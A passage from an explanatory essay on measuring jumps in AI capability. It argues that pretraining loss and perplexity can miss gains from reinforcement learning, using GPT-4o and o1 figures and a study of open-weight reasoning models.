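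The choice of scale affects how large any such leap looks. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way temperature does. The same improvement looks moderate as a rise from 16 to 22 steps but looks like a breakthrough as a rise from no complete attacks to three in ten. Expressing a gain as an equivalent amount of compute or years of earlier progress makes comparisons easier, but the result still depends on the test and trend a researcher chooses.

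### Why loss can miss a jump

Loss, the usual measure of a training run, can miss a jump in ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use perplexity, another way of expressing loss, to compare their models and agree on safety standards. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once that loss fell to about 0.76. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rose from roughly 37% to 47%, and it is hard to tell from that change how much more the newer models could do.

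Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's capability index, according to figures reported by The Rupture Brief.

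Anthropic has estimated that its own models improve by about 13.6 points a year on a similar index. At that rate, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 equals about 14 months of progress. OpenAI released o1 about four months after GPT-4o, so o1 was around ten months ahead of the trend, close to the earlier estimate for reasoning models. Measured against the slower trend before 2024, it could be more than a year ahead. But GPT-4o may not have been the best model available just before o1, so o1's gain over the best earlier model was probably smaller than its gain over GPT-4o.

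The problem extends beyond o1. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied open-weight reasoning models. With the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model held fixed, their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best public models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Progress would therefore have continued at about half the pace with no improvement in pretraining loss. Ivanov warns that this may not hold for the leading private models, especially if developers put even more of their effort into later training.

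The pretraining loss could stay on trend while a developer corrected a serious hidden error in reinforcement learning or in how the finished model uses compute. Small experiments that track only the loss would not reveal such an error either.
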